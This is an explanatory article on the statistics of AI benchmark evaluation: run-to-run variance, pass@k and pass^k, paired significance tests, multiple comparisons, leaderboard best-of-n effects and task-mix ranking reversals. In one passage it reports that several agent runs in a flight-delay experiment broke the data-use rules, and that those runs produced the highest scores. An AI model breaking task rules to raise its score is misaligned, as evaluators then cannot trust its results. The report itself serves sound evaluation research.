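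Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores steadier. The standard deviation rose in four of the six rows and stayed the same in the other two. Runs did diverge later at temperature 0. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the first differing token was typically the 5th at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0. But at both temperatures the first difference typically came within the first 1% of the transcript, when almost the whole task was still to be done.

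Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs about nine runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement reliably, and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. These figures apply only to the same 500 tasks.

Results on individual tasks vary much more between runs than the total score does. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark of web development, one coding model attempted the same 980 tasks twice at temperature 0, and 113 of the results (11.5%) changed between pass and fail. For a second model, 104 of 820 changed. Changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out in the total. If each of the 113 changes was equally likely to go either way, the two totals would typically differ by about 11 tasks, or 1.1 points. On a short task list, the changes cancel out less fully, so the score moves more. *Jais 3* (2026), which covers a family of Arabic models, ran each model three times on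 every benchmark. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point, and the most variable benchmarks tended to be small, with 100 or 180 questions.

### At least one success, or success every time

With several attempts per task, an evaluator can report more than the average. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a task that a model solves with probability x, these are:

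pass@k = 1 − (1 − x)^k

pass^k = x^k

Evaluators don't know x, so they estimate both measures from the attempts they have. If a model made m attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the usual estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formulas give the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success, for pass@k, or only successes, for pass^k. If a model solved a task in 6 of 10 attempts, there are 45 possible pairs of attempts. Six pairs contain only failures and 15 contain only successes, so pass@2 is 39/45, or 87%, and pass^2 is 15/45, or 33%. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks. With k = 1, both measures equal the ordinary pass rate.

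DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% on all five (pass^5). If it had the same 34.4% chance on every task, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 would be 0.5%. The actual figures are much closer together because the agent almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, solving 63.5% of tasks on a single attempt, 76.2% at least once in five and 49.1% on all five.

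The choice of measure can change which model looks better. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 simulated office tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Automatic checks compared the final state of the database with the correct one. GPT-6 Astra and the open model Kimi-K3 were almost tied on one attempt.

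| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| pass@20 | 71.0% | 93.9% |
| pass^20 | 46.9% | 17.6% |
| Tasks never solved in 20 attempts | 147 | 31 |
| Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | 231 | 68 |

Kimi-K3 can solve far more of the tasks at least occasionally, but GPT-6 Astra is far more dependable on the ones it can solve. Li and colleagues computed pass^20 by raising each task's success rate to the 20th power, which slightly overstates it. The usual estimate gives 45.6% and 13.4%, which leaves the models in the same order. Pass^k is the more useful measure for someone who wants an agent to process refunds without supervision, and pass@k for someone who can try many times and keep whatever works.

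But pass@k is only useful to people who can recognise a success. In the data from Li and colleagues, about 85% of failed attempts by 12 models ended normally, with a final message and no open question, so a user reading the conversation might not have noticed the failure. Picking the attempt with the highest score can also mean picking one that broke the rules. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), agents were asked to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment broke the rules about which data the program could use, and those ten included the seven highest scores.

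### Whether stronger models vary less

The models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested are well behind the current frontier. A model that improves from 50% to 95% on a set of tasks will vary less between runs on those tasks, because a task that it always solves adds no variation. But evaluators then tend to move to harder tasks, and the evidence from 2026 on whether better models are steadier is mixed.

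Li and colleagues gave each model 20 attempts at each task. GPT-6 Astra got the same result every time on 75% of tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 68%, GPT-5.4 on 34% and Kimi-K3 on 20%. GPT-5.4 was much less consistent than Claude Opus 5, even though the two scored nearly the same on a single attempt. Some of this variation comes from outside the tested model, because another model played the customer and worded its replies differently each time.

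*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggests that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of increasing length and found that the variance of the four best models more than doubled on long tasks. The six weaker models showed little or no increase because they failed the long tasks fairly uniformly. In *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents operate business software through a browser, often for more than 100 steps. Taking the best of three attempts raised the scores of four recent models by about 8 points.

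Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured the variation on one task by running six combinations of scaffold and open model 52 times each. They tested every resulting program on a million flights that the agents had not seen, and scored it by the chance that it ranked a late flight above a punctual one. Among runs that followed the rules, the typical standard deviation between runs of one combination was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' average scores. When they compared two scaffolds on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker scaffold scored higher 28% to 44% of the time.

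They also compared GLM-5.3 with its smaller sibling, GLM-5.3 Flash. Over roughly 150 runs each, the larger model was better by seven standard errors, so the difference is almost certainly real. A single run of each would still have favoured the smaller model 28% of the time. These runs covered only one task, and averaging over a whole benchmark reduces much of the variation. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests models on particle physics software, ran ten model deployments through the full suite five times each, and 82.5% of the pass or fail results never changed. The remaining variation was still too large to rank deployments whose scores differed by only one or two passes.

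### What repeats can reduce

Repeating the evaluation and averaging the results makes the score more precise, but only up to a point. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of tasks and a part from repeated attempts. Let n be the number of tasks and K the number of attempts at each. Each task has its own true success rate x, and Var(x) measures how much this rate differs between tasks. The variance of a single attempt at a task, σ², is x(1 − x), and E[σ²] is its average over tasks. Then:

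Var(score) = ( Var(x) + E[σ²]/K ) / n

Running more attempts per task shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both. If the evaluator cares only about this fixed list of tasks, the Var(x) term drops out and repeats can reduce the error as far as the budget allows. For a claim about similar tasks in general, the Var(x) term remains, and repeats don't reduce it.

Miller works through an example in which the tasks' success rates, x, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Var(x) is then 1/12, and E[σ²], the average of x(1 − x), is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With one attempt per task, the two parts add up to 1/4. With two attempts, the sum is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6, a third less. With four, it is 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8, half the original. More attempts can't bring the sum below 1/12, so repeats remove at most two thirds of the variance.

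The table applies this to a benchmark with 20 tasks and compares it with spending the same attempts on new tasks.

| Attempts per task | Variance compared with one attempt | Standard error, 20 tasks | Standard error if every attempt used a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 11.2 points | 11.2 points (20 tasks) |
| 2 | 67% | 9.1 | 7.9 (40 tasks) |
| 4 | 50% | 7.9 | 5.6 (80 tasks) |
| 6 | 44% | 7.5 | 4.6 (120 tasks) |
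| Unlimited | 33% | 6.5 | approaches 0 |

In this example, 60 tasks with one attempt each are as informative as 20 tasks with unlimited attempts. Repeats can't replace tasks.

In practice, repeating runs often helps even less. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, which left little randomness to average away. Unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. The researchers used a low temperature of 0.3 and tested single answers rather than agents, so repeats could help more in other settings. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the standard deviation of 1.5 points implies that variation between runs accounts for roughly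 half the variance of a single run's score. Unlimited repeats would then narrow its interval by about 30%.

The results from Li and colleagues allow the same calculation for newer models. The standard error of GPT-6 Astra's score would be 2.19 points after one run of their 507 tasks and 2.03 after 20 runs, or 10,140 attempts. Kimi-K3 is less consistent, so its standard error would fall further, from 2.20 to 1.55.

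A common mistake that hides this limit is to treat repeated attempts at a problem as independent tasks, for example by counting five runs of 99 problems as 495 tasks. Attempts at the same problem form a cluster, just like questions about the same text passage. Zhou and colleagues found that the resulting interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems. For the fixed list, it was about twice as wide as necessary, because the calculation counted differences in difficulty as randomness.

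Repeats can still be a sensible purchase, because good tasks are expensive to write. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of attempts per task that gives the most precision for a given budget:

best K = √( (E[σ²] / Var(x)) × (cost of a new task / cost of one attempt) )

On the paper's benchmark, repeating attempts became worthwhile once adding a new problem took more than about 3.5 times the resources of one attempt. The paper also recommends two or three runs because, with only one, an evaluator can't tell how much of the variance comes from the tasks and how much from the attempts.

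### Why a lower temperature is no cure

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove randomness instead of running repeats, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at the lower temperature. Take a set of true-or-false questions with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, as before. At temperature 0, a model that was right 60% of the time on a question is always right, and one that was right 40% of the time is always wrong. Every success rate becomes 0 or 1, so E[σ²] falls to zero but Var(x) triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for one attempt is still 1/4, and repeats can no longer reduce any of it.

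Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. If the success rates on the questions are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average is 67% at temperature 1. At temperature 0 it rises to 75%, because three quarters of the questions had success rates above 50%. A real agent's score can fall instead. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other when Bjarnason and colleagues set its temperature to 0, so a low-temperature test would badly understate the performance its users get.

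LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that gives identical output for identical requests, even above temperature 0, but runs about 34% slower on average. Repeatable output helps with finding bugs, but it doesn't make the score a better estimate, since repeating the request only returns the same random draw.

### Repeats matter more in comparisons

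Averaging several attempts helps more when comparing two models. If both face the same tasks, a hard task tends to lower both scores, so much of its effect cancels out in the difference, but the randomness in their answers doesn't. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that scores usually varied more from repeated answers than from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, an old set of 164 coding problems, a typical pair of models had to be about 8 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant with one answer per problem. Averaging many answers per problem reduced this to 2 to 4 points.

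## Testing whether the gap between two models is real

In the example with 20 tasks, model A scored 65% and model B scored 45%, each with a standard error of about 11 points. The standard error of the 20-point gap depends on whether the two models tend to fail the same tasks.

### Comparing results task by task

If the models faced different tasks, or if only their total scores are public, the errors of the two scores are independent and their variances add up:

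standard error of the gap, unpaired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

For A and B, this gives 15.4 points. But both models attempted the same 20 tasks, so an evaluator can make a paired comparison by subtracting B's result from A's on each task. The difference is +1 if only A solved the task, −1 if only B did, and 0 if both solved it or both failed. The average difference is the gap, and the spread of the differences gives its standard error. If A alone solved b of the n tasks and B alone solved c:

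standard error of the gap, paired = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

With b = 6 and c = 2, this is √7.2 / 20, or 13.4 points.

Pairing helps when the same tasks are hard for both models, because much of the effect of a hard task then cancels out. The variance of a difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), where Cov, the covariance, is positive if the models tend to succeed and fail together. In the example, the correlation between the two models' results is only 0.24, so pairing reduces the standard error by 13%. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce it by 29%, the same reduction as doubling the number of tasks. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it takes no extra runs, but it requires task-by-task results, not just totals.

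### An exact test

The usual 95% interval for the gap runs from −6 to +46 points, but it relies on the normal approximation, which is unreliable for 20 tasks. McNemar's test, from 1947, has an exact version that avoids the approximation. It ignores the 12 tasks on which A and B had the same result, since these don't favour either model. If the models are equally good, each of the other eight tasks is as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that eight tosses give a split at least as uneven as 6 to 2, in either direction:

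p = 2 × ( C(8,6) + C(8,7) + C(8,8) ) / 2⁸ = 2 × (28 + 8 + 1) / 256 = 0.29

Two equally good models that disagreed on eight of 20 tasks would produce a gap of at least 20 points 29% of the time. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 0.05. A 20-point lead on 20 tasks is therefore far from significant here, but the same proportions on enough tasks would be significant.

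| Tasks | Solved only by A | Solved only by B | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 40 | 12 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 60 | 18 | 6 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 60 | 20 | 0.000009 |

The test can't reach significance with fewer than six disagreements, since even a 5 to 0 split gives p = 0.06. A significant gap on 20 tasks is therefore at least 30 percentage points. If the true gap is 10 points, any 20-task evaluation in which the better model has a significant lead overstates the gap at least threefold.

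For 15 to 100 tasks, Arawjo recommends a slightly less strict version, the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed. It gives a p-value of 0.18 for A and B. For a confidence interval for the gap, Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price method, which adds one imaginary task solved only by A and one solved only by B, then applies the usual formula. This gives an interval of −9 to +45 points.

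*DRBENCHER* (2026) applied McNemar's test to agents answering 268 questions that required looking up facts and calculating with them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4%, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.24). The gap between Opus and GPT-5.2, which scored 10.6%, was significant (p < 0.001).

### Why overlapping intervals don't show a tie

Readers often compare two models by checking whether their error bars overlap. In the 60-task version of the example, the Wilson intervals are 52.4% to 75.8% for A and 33.1% to 57.5% for B. The intervals overlap by five points, yet the paired test gives p = 0.02.

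The overlap rule is too strict because it adds the two margins of error, as if both scores were likely to be off by the full margin in opposite directions. If both scores have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping when the gap reaches 3.92 standard errors. But a gap of 2.77 standard errors is significant for independent scores, and 1.96 is enough for paired scores with a correlation of 0.5.

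Some published methods still use the rule that *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends, which is to declare a difference only if the two models' intervals don't overlap. This rule rarely produces a false winner, but it misses many real differences.

Using overlap to show that two models are equal is riskier. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, treats two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. But suppose two models each solve 10 of 20 tasks. Both have the same interval, from about 30% to 70%, yet if the results are independent, the true gap could be 30 points in either direction. To show that two models are equivalent, an evaluator needs an interval for the gap that contains only differences too small to matter.

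### When winning two benchmarks out of three is weak evidence

Miller illustrates paired comparison with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon scores higher on MATH (mathematics problems), while Dreadnought leads by slightly larger margins on HumanEval (coding) and MGSM (school maths in several languages).

| Benchmark | Tasks | Galleon | Dreadnought | Galleon's lead | 95% interval for the lead |
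|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 points | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Dreadnought wins two of the three comparisons, but Galleon's win on MATH is better evidence than either of its losses because only the MATH interval excludes zero. HumanEval has too few tasks to settle a 3-point difference. MGSM's 2,500 tasks come from only 250 problems, so Miller uses clustered standard errors. Without that correction, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.0 point instead of 1.7, and Dreadnought's lead there would wrongly look significant.

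The results support the claim that Galleon is better at problems like those in MATH, but they don't settle which model is better overall. Miller suggests that a careful analyst would tend to choose Galleon. That goes too far, because the two results that aren't significant still carry some information, and both favour Dreadnought. If all three benchmarks count equally, Dreadnought is ahead by 1.1 points, with an interval from 0.7 points behind to 2.9 ahead.

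### How many tasks are enough

An evaluator can work out before a test how small a gap it is likely to detect. Suppose the true gap is δ (delta), and the evaluator will declare a winner if the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which limits false alarms to 5%. The measured gap will vary around δ in a bell curve, and 80% of the time it will be higher than δ minus 0.84 standard errors. To detect the gap with 80% probability, which statisticians call 80% power, that point must lie at the threshold:

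δ − 0.84 × SE = 1.96 × SE, so δ = 2.8 × SE

This δ is the minimum detectable difference. The standard error depends on two kinds of variance, as it does for a single score. Let ω² (omega squared) be the variance across tasks of the difference between the models' true success rates, σ_A² and σ_B² the average variances of single attempts, and K the number of attempts per task. Then SE² = (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n, and solving for the number of tasks gives:

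n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

In Miller's example, ω² = 1/9 and the answers have no randomness. Detecting a 3-point gap then takes 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03², or about 969 tasks, and Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. Miller mistakenly derives 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the models, which actually gives 1/12 and so 727 tasks. The 1/9 figure corresponds to a correlation of 1/3, which is also plausible.

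The assumption about randomness matters more. It holds if the evaluator can read the probability that a model assigns to the right answer, which isn't possible for agents or for models that reason before they answer. Detecting a 3-point gap takes about 3,900 tasks if each model makes one ordinary attempt per task and σ_A² and σ_B² are both 1/6, the value Miller uses elsewhere.

Running each task several times can partly make up for having few tasks. Miller calculates that on a benchmark with 198 tasks, the size of GPQA-Diamond, making ten attempts per task instead of one would reduce the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Even unlimited attempts would only reduce it to about 6.6 points.

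When each model gets one pass/fail attempt per task, the only input the formula needs is the share of tasks that one model passes and the other fails. In the running example, that share is 8 out of 20, or 40%.

| Number of tasks | Minimum detectable difference if models disagree on 40% of tasks | If they disagree on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 points | 16 points |
| 198 | 12 | 9 |
| 500 | 8 | 6 |
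| 1,000 | 6 | 4 |

These differences are larger if the tasks form clusters. An evaluator can often estimate the inputs from earlier results because, as Wang found, most benchmarks have a characteristic and highly predictable level of total noise, whichever two models one compares.

### The probability that A is better

A p-value of 0.29 means that, 29% of the time, equally good models would show a gap at least as large as the one observed. It is not the probability that the models are equal. Most readers want to know how likely A is to be better, and calculating that requires a Bayesian analysis, which needs a starting assumption about the models.

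Bowyer and colleagues describe a simple version. A computer draws thousands of pairs of rates from the distributions behind the Beta intervals, which are Beta(14, 8) for A and Beta(10, 12) for B. A's rate is higher in 89% of the pairs.

This version does not use the pairing. A simple paired version uses only the eight tasks on which the models disagreed, with the starting assumption that every long-run split between A and B on such tasks is equally likely. Given that A won six of these tasks and B won two, the probability that A wins more than half of such tasks in the long run is 91%.

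A 91% chance that A is better is compatible with a p-value of 0.29 because the two numbers measure different things. The 91% is the probability that A is better by any margin, however small, and it depends on the starting assumption. If A and B are two versions of the same model, for example, the evaluator may expect them to be close. Giving that expectation as much weight as 18 earlier disagreements split 9 to 9 lowers the probability to 78%. With 200 tasks in the same proportions, the probability would be above 99.9% under either assumption.

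Bowyer and colleagues recommend a fuller Bayesian paired method that also estimates how strongly the models' results are correlated. In their simulations, it was much more accurate on small task sets than the standard methods. Arawjo later found that the Bonett-Price interval did better in the worst cases and was much faster to compute, so an evaluator who only wants an interval doesn't need the Bayesian method.

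### Testing many pairs at once

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one comparison. A leaderboard with nine models contains 36 pairs, and if all nine were equally good, about two of those pairs would still look significantly different on average. This doesn't affect someone who chose two models before seeing any results, but anyone who picks out the largest gap on a leaderboard has in effect tested every pair.

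Holm's method corrects for multiple comparisons by making it harder for a difference to count as significant. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of comparisons, the next by one less, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, it is raised to match. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) compared models on matching 546 patients' descriptions to a medical specialty. Gemini was right and Grok wrong on 17 descriptions, and the reverse was true on 6, which gives p = 0.035. This was the second smallest of four p-values, so Holm's method multiplied it by three, to 0.104, and the difference was no longer significant.

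Correcting for multiple comparisons can matter even on very large benchmarks. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the scores of nine older models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These three gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points, and all would have been significant without the correction. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test. A paired test might have found some of these gaps significant.

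Holm's method guards against the worst case, in which the comparisons are unrelated. Comparisons on a shared set of tasks are strongly related, so Arawjo recommends methods that use this relationship, such as the Romano-Wolf procedure for 30 or more tasks. These methods protect equally well against false alarms and detect more of the real differences.

### Picking the best of several tries

The highest of several scores is also likely to be partly luck. If ten equally good candidates have independent errors, the best score will on average be 1.5 standard errors too high. A coding agent's score on SWE-bench Verified typically varies by 1.5 points between runs, so reporting the best of ten runs would add about 2.3 points.

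The best-known case is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many private variants of their models on the leaderboard and did not have to publish all the scores. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which also has models on the leaderboard.

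Researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to a leaderboard without telling its operators. One copy received a rating of 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. It also rejected the paper's claim that private testing could add about 100 points, which came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread between variants. (The paper is inconsistent about this gain, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.) LMArena estimated that the best of 50 variants would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this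 gain would shrink to zero as new votes arrived.

The two ratings were statistically compatible, as the operators say and as ratings of identical models should be. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only the higher rating benefits from the noise. Each rating had a margin of error of roughly 21 points, or a standard error of about 11. With errors that large, the best of 27 identical copies would start about 21 points too high on average.

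If the variants really differ, some of the gain is real, because the company has found a version that voters prefer. The operators promised that if more than ten models had been tested in parallel, they would mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes after release. This is sensible because the new votes aren't used to choose the winning variant. A fixed benchmark has no new data like this, and running the winner again on the same tasks would not remove any advantage it got from tasks that happened to suit it.

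### Models that pool information

Hierarchical models offer another way to handle many small comparisons. Instead of treating each category of tasks separately, they assume that a model's pass rates in different categories come from a common distribution, and estimate that distribution together with the individual rates. This pulls extreme results towards the average, most strongly where there are few tasks. In a simplified form:

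estimate = w × (category's own score) + (1 − w) × (overall score)

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ (tau) is the standard deviation of true pass rates between categories, and SE is the standard error of the category's score. Suppose a model scores 65% overall but solves all four tasks in one category, and τ is 15 points. The SE for four tasks is about 24 points, so w is 0.28 and the estimate for that category is 75% instead of 100%.

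Luettgau and colleagues built HiBayES for this kind of analysis, with levels for models, subject areas, benchmarks and repeated attempts. They argue that it gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, and that it needs no separate correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything together. Pooling reduces false alarms by pulling estimates that are extreme by chance toward the average. But it doesn't guarantee a fixed error rate as Holm's method does, and how well it protects against false alarms depends on how well its assumptions fit the data.

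In one of their examples, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both long outdated, attempted four benchmarks with 257 to 3,498 tasks each. The hierarchical model found similar differences to ordinary t-tests, as expected with so much data. In another, four models attempted 165 agent tasks. They usually either passed a task on every attempt or failed it on every attempt, and a statistical model that gave each task its own success rate fitted these results better than one that didn't. Both examples use real results, for which nobody knows the true pass rates, so they can't show how often the intervals are right. With only two subject areas, as in their first example, the data also contain little information about how much areas differ, so the starting assumptions strongly influence the results.

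NIST applies a related method, the generalised linear mixed model, to 22 models on GPQA-Diamond and two other benchmarks. In its simplest form, the model is:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the task

NIST used all 22 models' results to estimate how hard each task is. For claims about similar questions in general, this method gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but it required more assumptions.

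The estimates also show patterns that a total score hides. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings had little to do with how hard the questions were for the models. In BIG-Bench Hard, models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging logical arguments. Compared with the logic problems, the models' answers to the same table question varied less between attempts, but their performance varied more between questions. Repeated attempts would therefore add less information for the table problems.

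### If the tasks are not a random sample

Generalizing from a benchmark to similar tasks means treating its tasks as a random sample from a population that Miller calls hypothetical. But benchmark developers don't choose tasks at random. They write or collect what they can, and keep tasks that a computer can grade and that aren't too easy for current models. One can fairly object that a standard error for such a sample has no clear meaning.

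One response is to make claims only about the fixed list of tasks, which requires no larger population. McNemar's test still works if the null hypothesis is that both models have the same chance of success on each task. Chandrahas includes a test based on the same logic, which randomly swaps the two models' results on each task and counts how often a gap as large as the observed one appears. McNemar's test is somewhat cautious when applied to the average gap on a fixed list, because it treats stable differences between the models on particular tasks as noise. Repeated runs allow a more sensitive test. But a gap that is significant for the list may not be significant for similar tasks in general, so an evaluator has to state which claim a test supports.

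Most readers want the wider claim, and the random-sample calculation is still useful as a minimum requirement for it. If a gap could easily be luck even with randomly drawn tasks, the way the authors actually chose the tasks will rarely make it more convincing. (An exception is a task set that deliberately covers every type of work in fixed proportions, which can be more precise than a random draw.) Even a significant gap may not hold more widely, because the authors may have left out a whole kind of work at which B is better. The standard error won't reveal that omission, and adding more tasks of the same kinds will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

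### Real gaps that are too small to matter

With enough data, even trivial gaps become statistically significant. Luettgau and colleagues note that in a comparison with thousands of tasks, much smaller differences would also have passed the test. A p-value depends on both the size of the gap and the amount of data, so the interval for the gap is more useful. An evaluator can compare that interval with the smallest difference that would change a decision, which they should ideally choose before seeing the results. The table assumes this difference is 5 points.

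| Comparison | 95% interval for the gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, 200 tasks (60 against 20) | +12 to +28 points | Large enough to matter |
| Gemini and Grok, 546 patient descriptions (17 against 6) | +0.4 to +3.9 | Too small to matter, even if real |
| Two invented models, 2,000 tasks (100 against 100) | −1.4 to +1.4 | Equal for practical purposes |
| A and B, 20 tasks (6 against 2) | −9 to +45 | Can't tell |

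The third and fourth comparisons are both "not significant", but only the third is evidence of a tie.

How large a difference must be to matter depends on how the model will be used and how high the scores are. Going from 50% to 51% removes one failure in 50, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of them. For a company that has to check and repair every failed job by hand, the second improvement would halve the work.

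## How the choice of tasks can reverse a ranking

Suppose a benchmark contains bug fixes and data analysis tasks. Model A solves 80% of the bug fixes and 30% of the data analysis tasks, while model B solves 70% and 45%. Which model scores higher overall depends on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contains.

| Share of bug fixes | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 70% | A by 10 points |
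| 70% | 65% | 62.5% | A by 2.5 |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | Tie |
| 50% | 55% | 57.5% | B by 2.5 |
| 0% | 30% | 45% | B by 15 |

If w is the share of bug fixes, A's lead in points is 10w − 15(1 − w), so A is ahead only when bug fixes make up more than 60% of the tasks.

These are true success rates, so the reversal isn't due to luck. With 100,000 tasks, an evaluator using the 70% mix would measure A's 2.5-point lead almost exactly, and another using an even mix would measure B's lead just as precisely. Both results would be correct for their mix of tasks, so a company that mostly needs bugs fixed should choose A, and one with an even mix of work should choose B.

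Changing the mix of tasks can reverse the order of two models only if each is better at some kind of task, because a model that is ahead on every kind wins under any mix. Separate scores for each kind of task are therefore more informative than the total, as long as each kind has enough tasks.

Averaging several benchmarks also requires choosing how much each one counts. In Miller's example with the invented models Galleon and Dreadnought, Dreadnought leads by 1.1 points if the three benchmarks count equally. Galleon leads by 0.7 points if each of the 7,664 tasks counts equally, because 5,000 of them are MATH problems. Composite indices, which merge many benchmarks into one number, require the same kind of choice.

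### Rankings that change with the benchmark

The argument that task choice decides winners goes back to *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021). Dehghani and colleagues ranked about 55 language models by their results on different selections of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, an old test of language understanding. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners. Nearly 60 of the 70 differed on the order of the top three. Dehghani and colleagues called this a lottery because a method's success depends partly on whether it suits the tasks that researchers happen to have adopted. They also warned that in fields without agreed benchmarks, researchers can choose tasks that suit their own method.

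The rankings of more recent models also change between benchmarks. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges that grade other models' answers. They measured how well each judge agreed with the correct labels on three benchmarks, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by four or more places between benchmarks. The table shows some of the ranks, calculated from the published scores.

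| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 4 (tied) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 20 | 17 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 17 | 5 | 10 |

Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three every time. (The paper also counts Claude Opus 4.6, but its own scores put that model just outside the top three on RewardBench.)

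Some of this movement is probably noise. On MT-Bench, the scores of all 21 judges fell within 13.5 points of each other, and judges with adjacent ranks were less than a point apart on average. With 2,391 comparisons, the standard error of a judge's raw agreement rate is already about 0.75 points, so chance could easily reorder judges in the middle of the table.

Luck can't explain the biggest changes, though. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the labels 84% of the time on MT-Bench and 66% on JudgeBench, while Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 85% to 96%. The MT-Bench labels show which of two answers people preferred, while the JudgeBench labels show which one is objectively correct, in subjects such as mathematics and coding. A model can be good at predicting preferences but poor at spotting a wrong proof.

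Benchmarks can also disagree when they claim to measure the same thing. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they tested, such as reasoning, bias or refusal of harmful requests. They excluded four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose answer format had distorted the results. They then compared the model rankings for every pair of the remaining benchmarks using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings.

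Capability benchmarks mostly produced similar rankings of the models. A reasoning benchmark's ranking was often about as close to a knowledge benchmark's as to another reasoning benchmark's. Safety benchmarks produced much less consistent rankings. Among those labelled as tests of refusal, bias or detection of unsafe content, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. Whether one model appears "safer" than another can therefore depend heavily on which test the evaluator chose.

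Some disagreement is expected. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so models that rank high on refusal tend to rank low on avoiding needless refusal. Desai and colleagues also caution that a concept like bias may have several parts that needn't correlate, so a weak correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is badly made.

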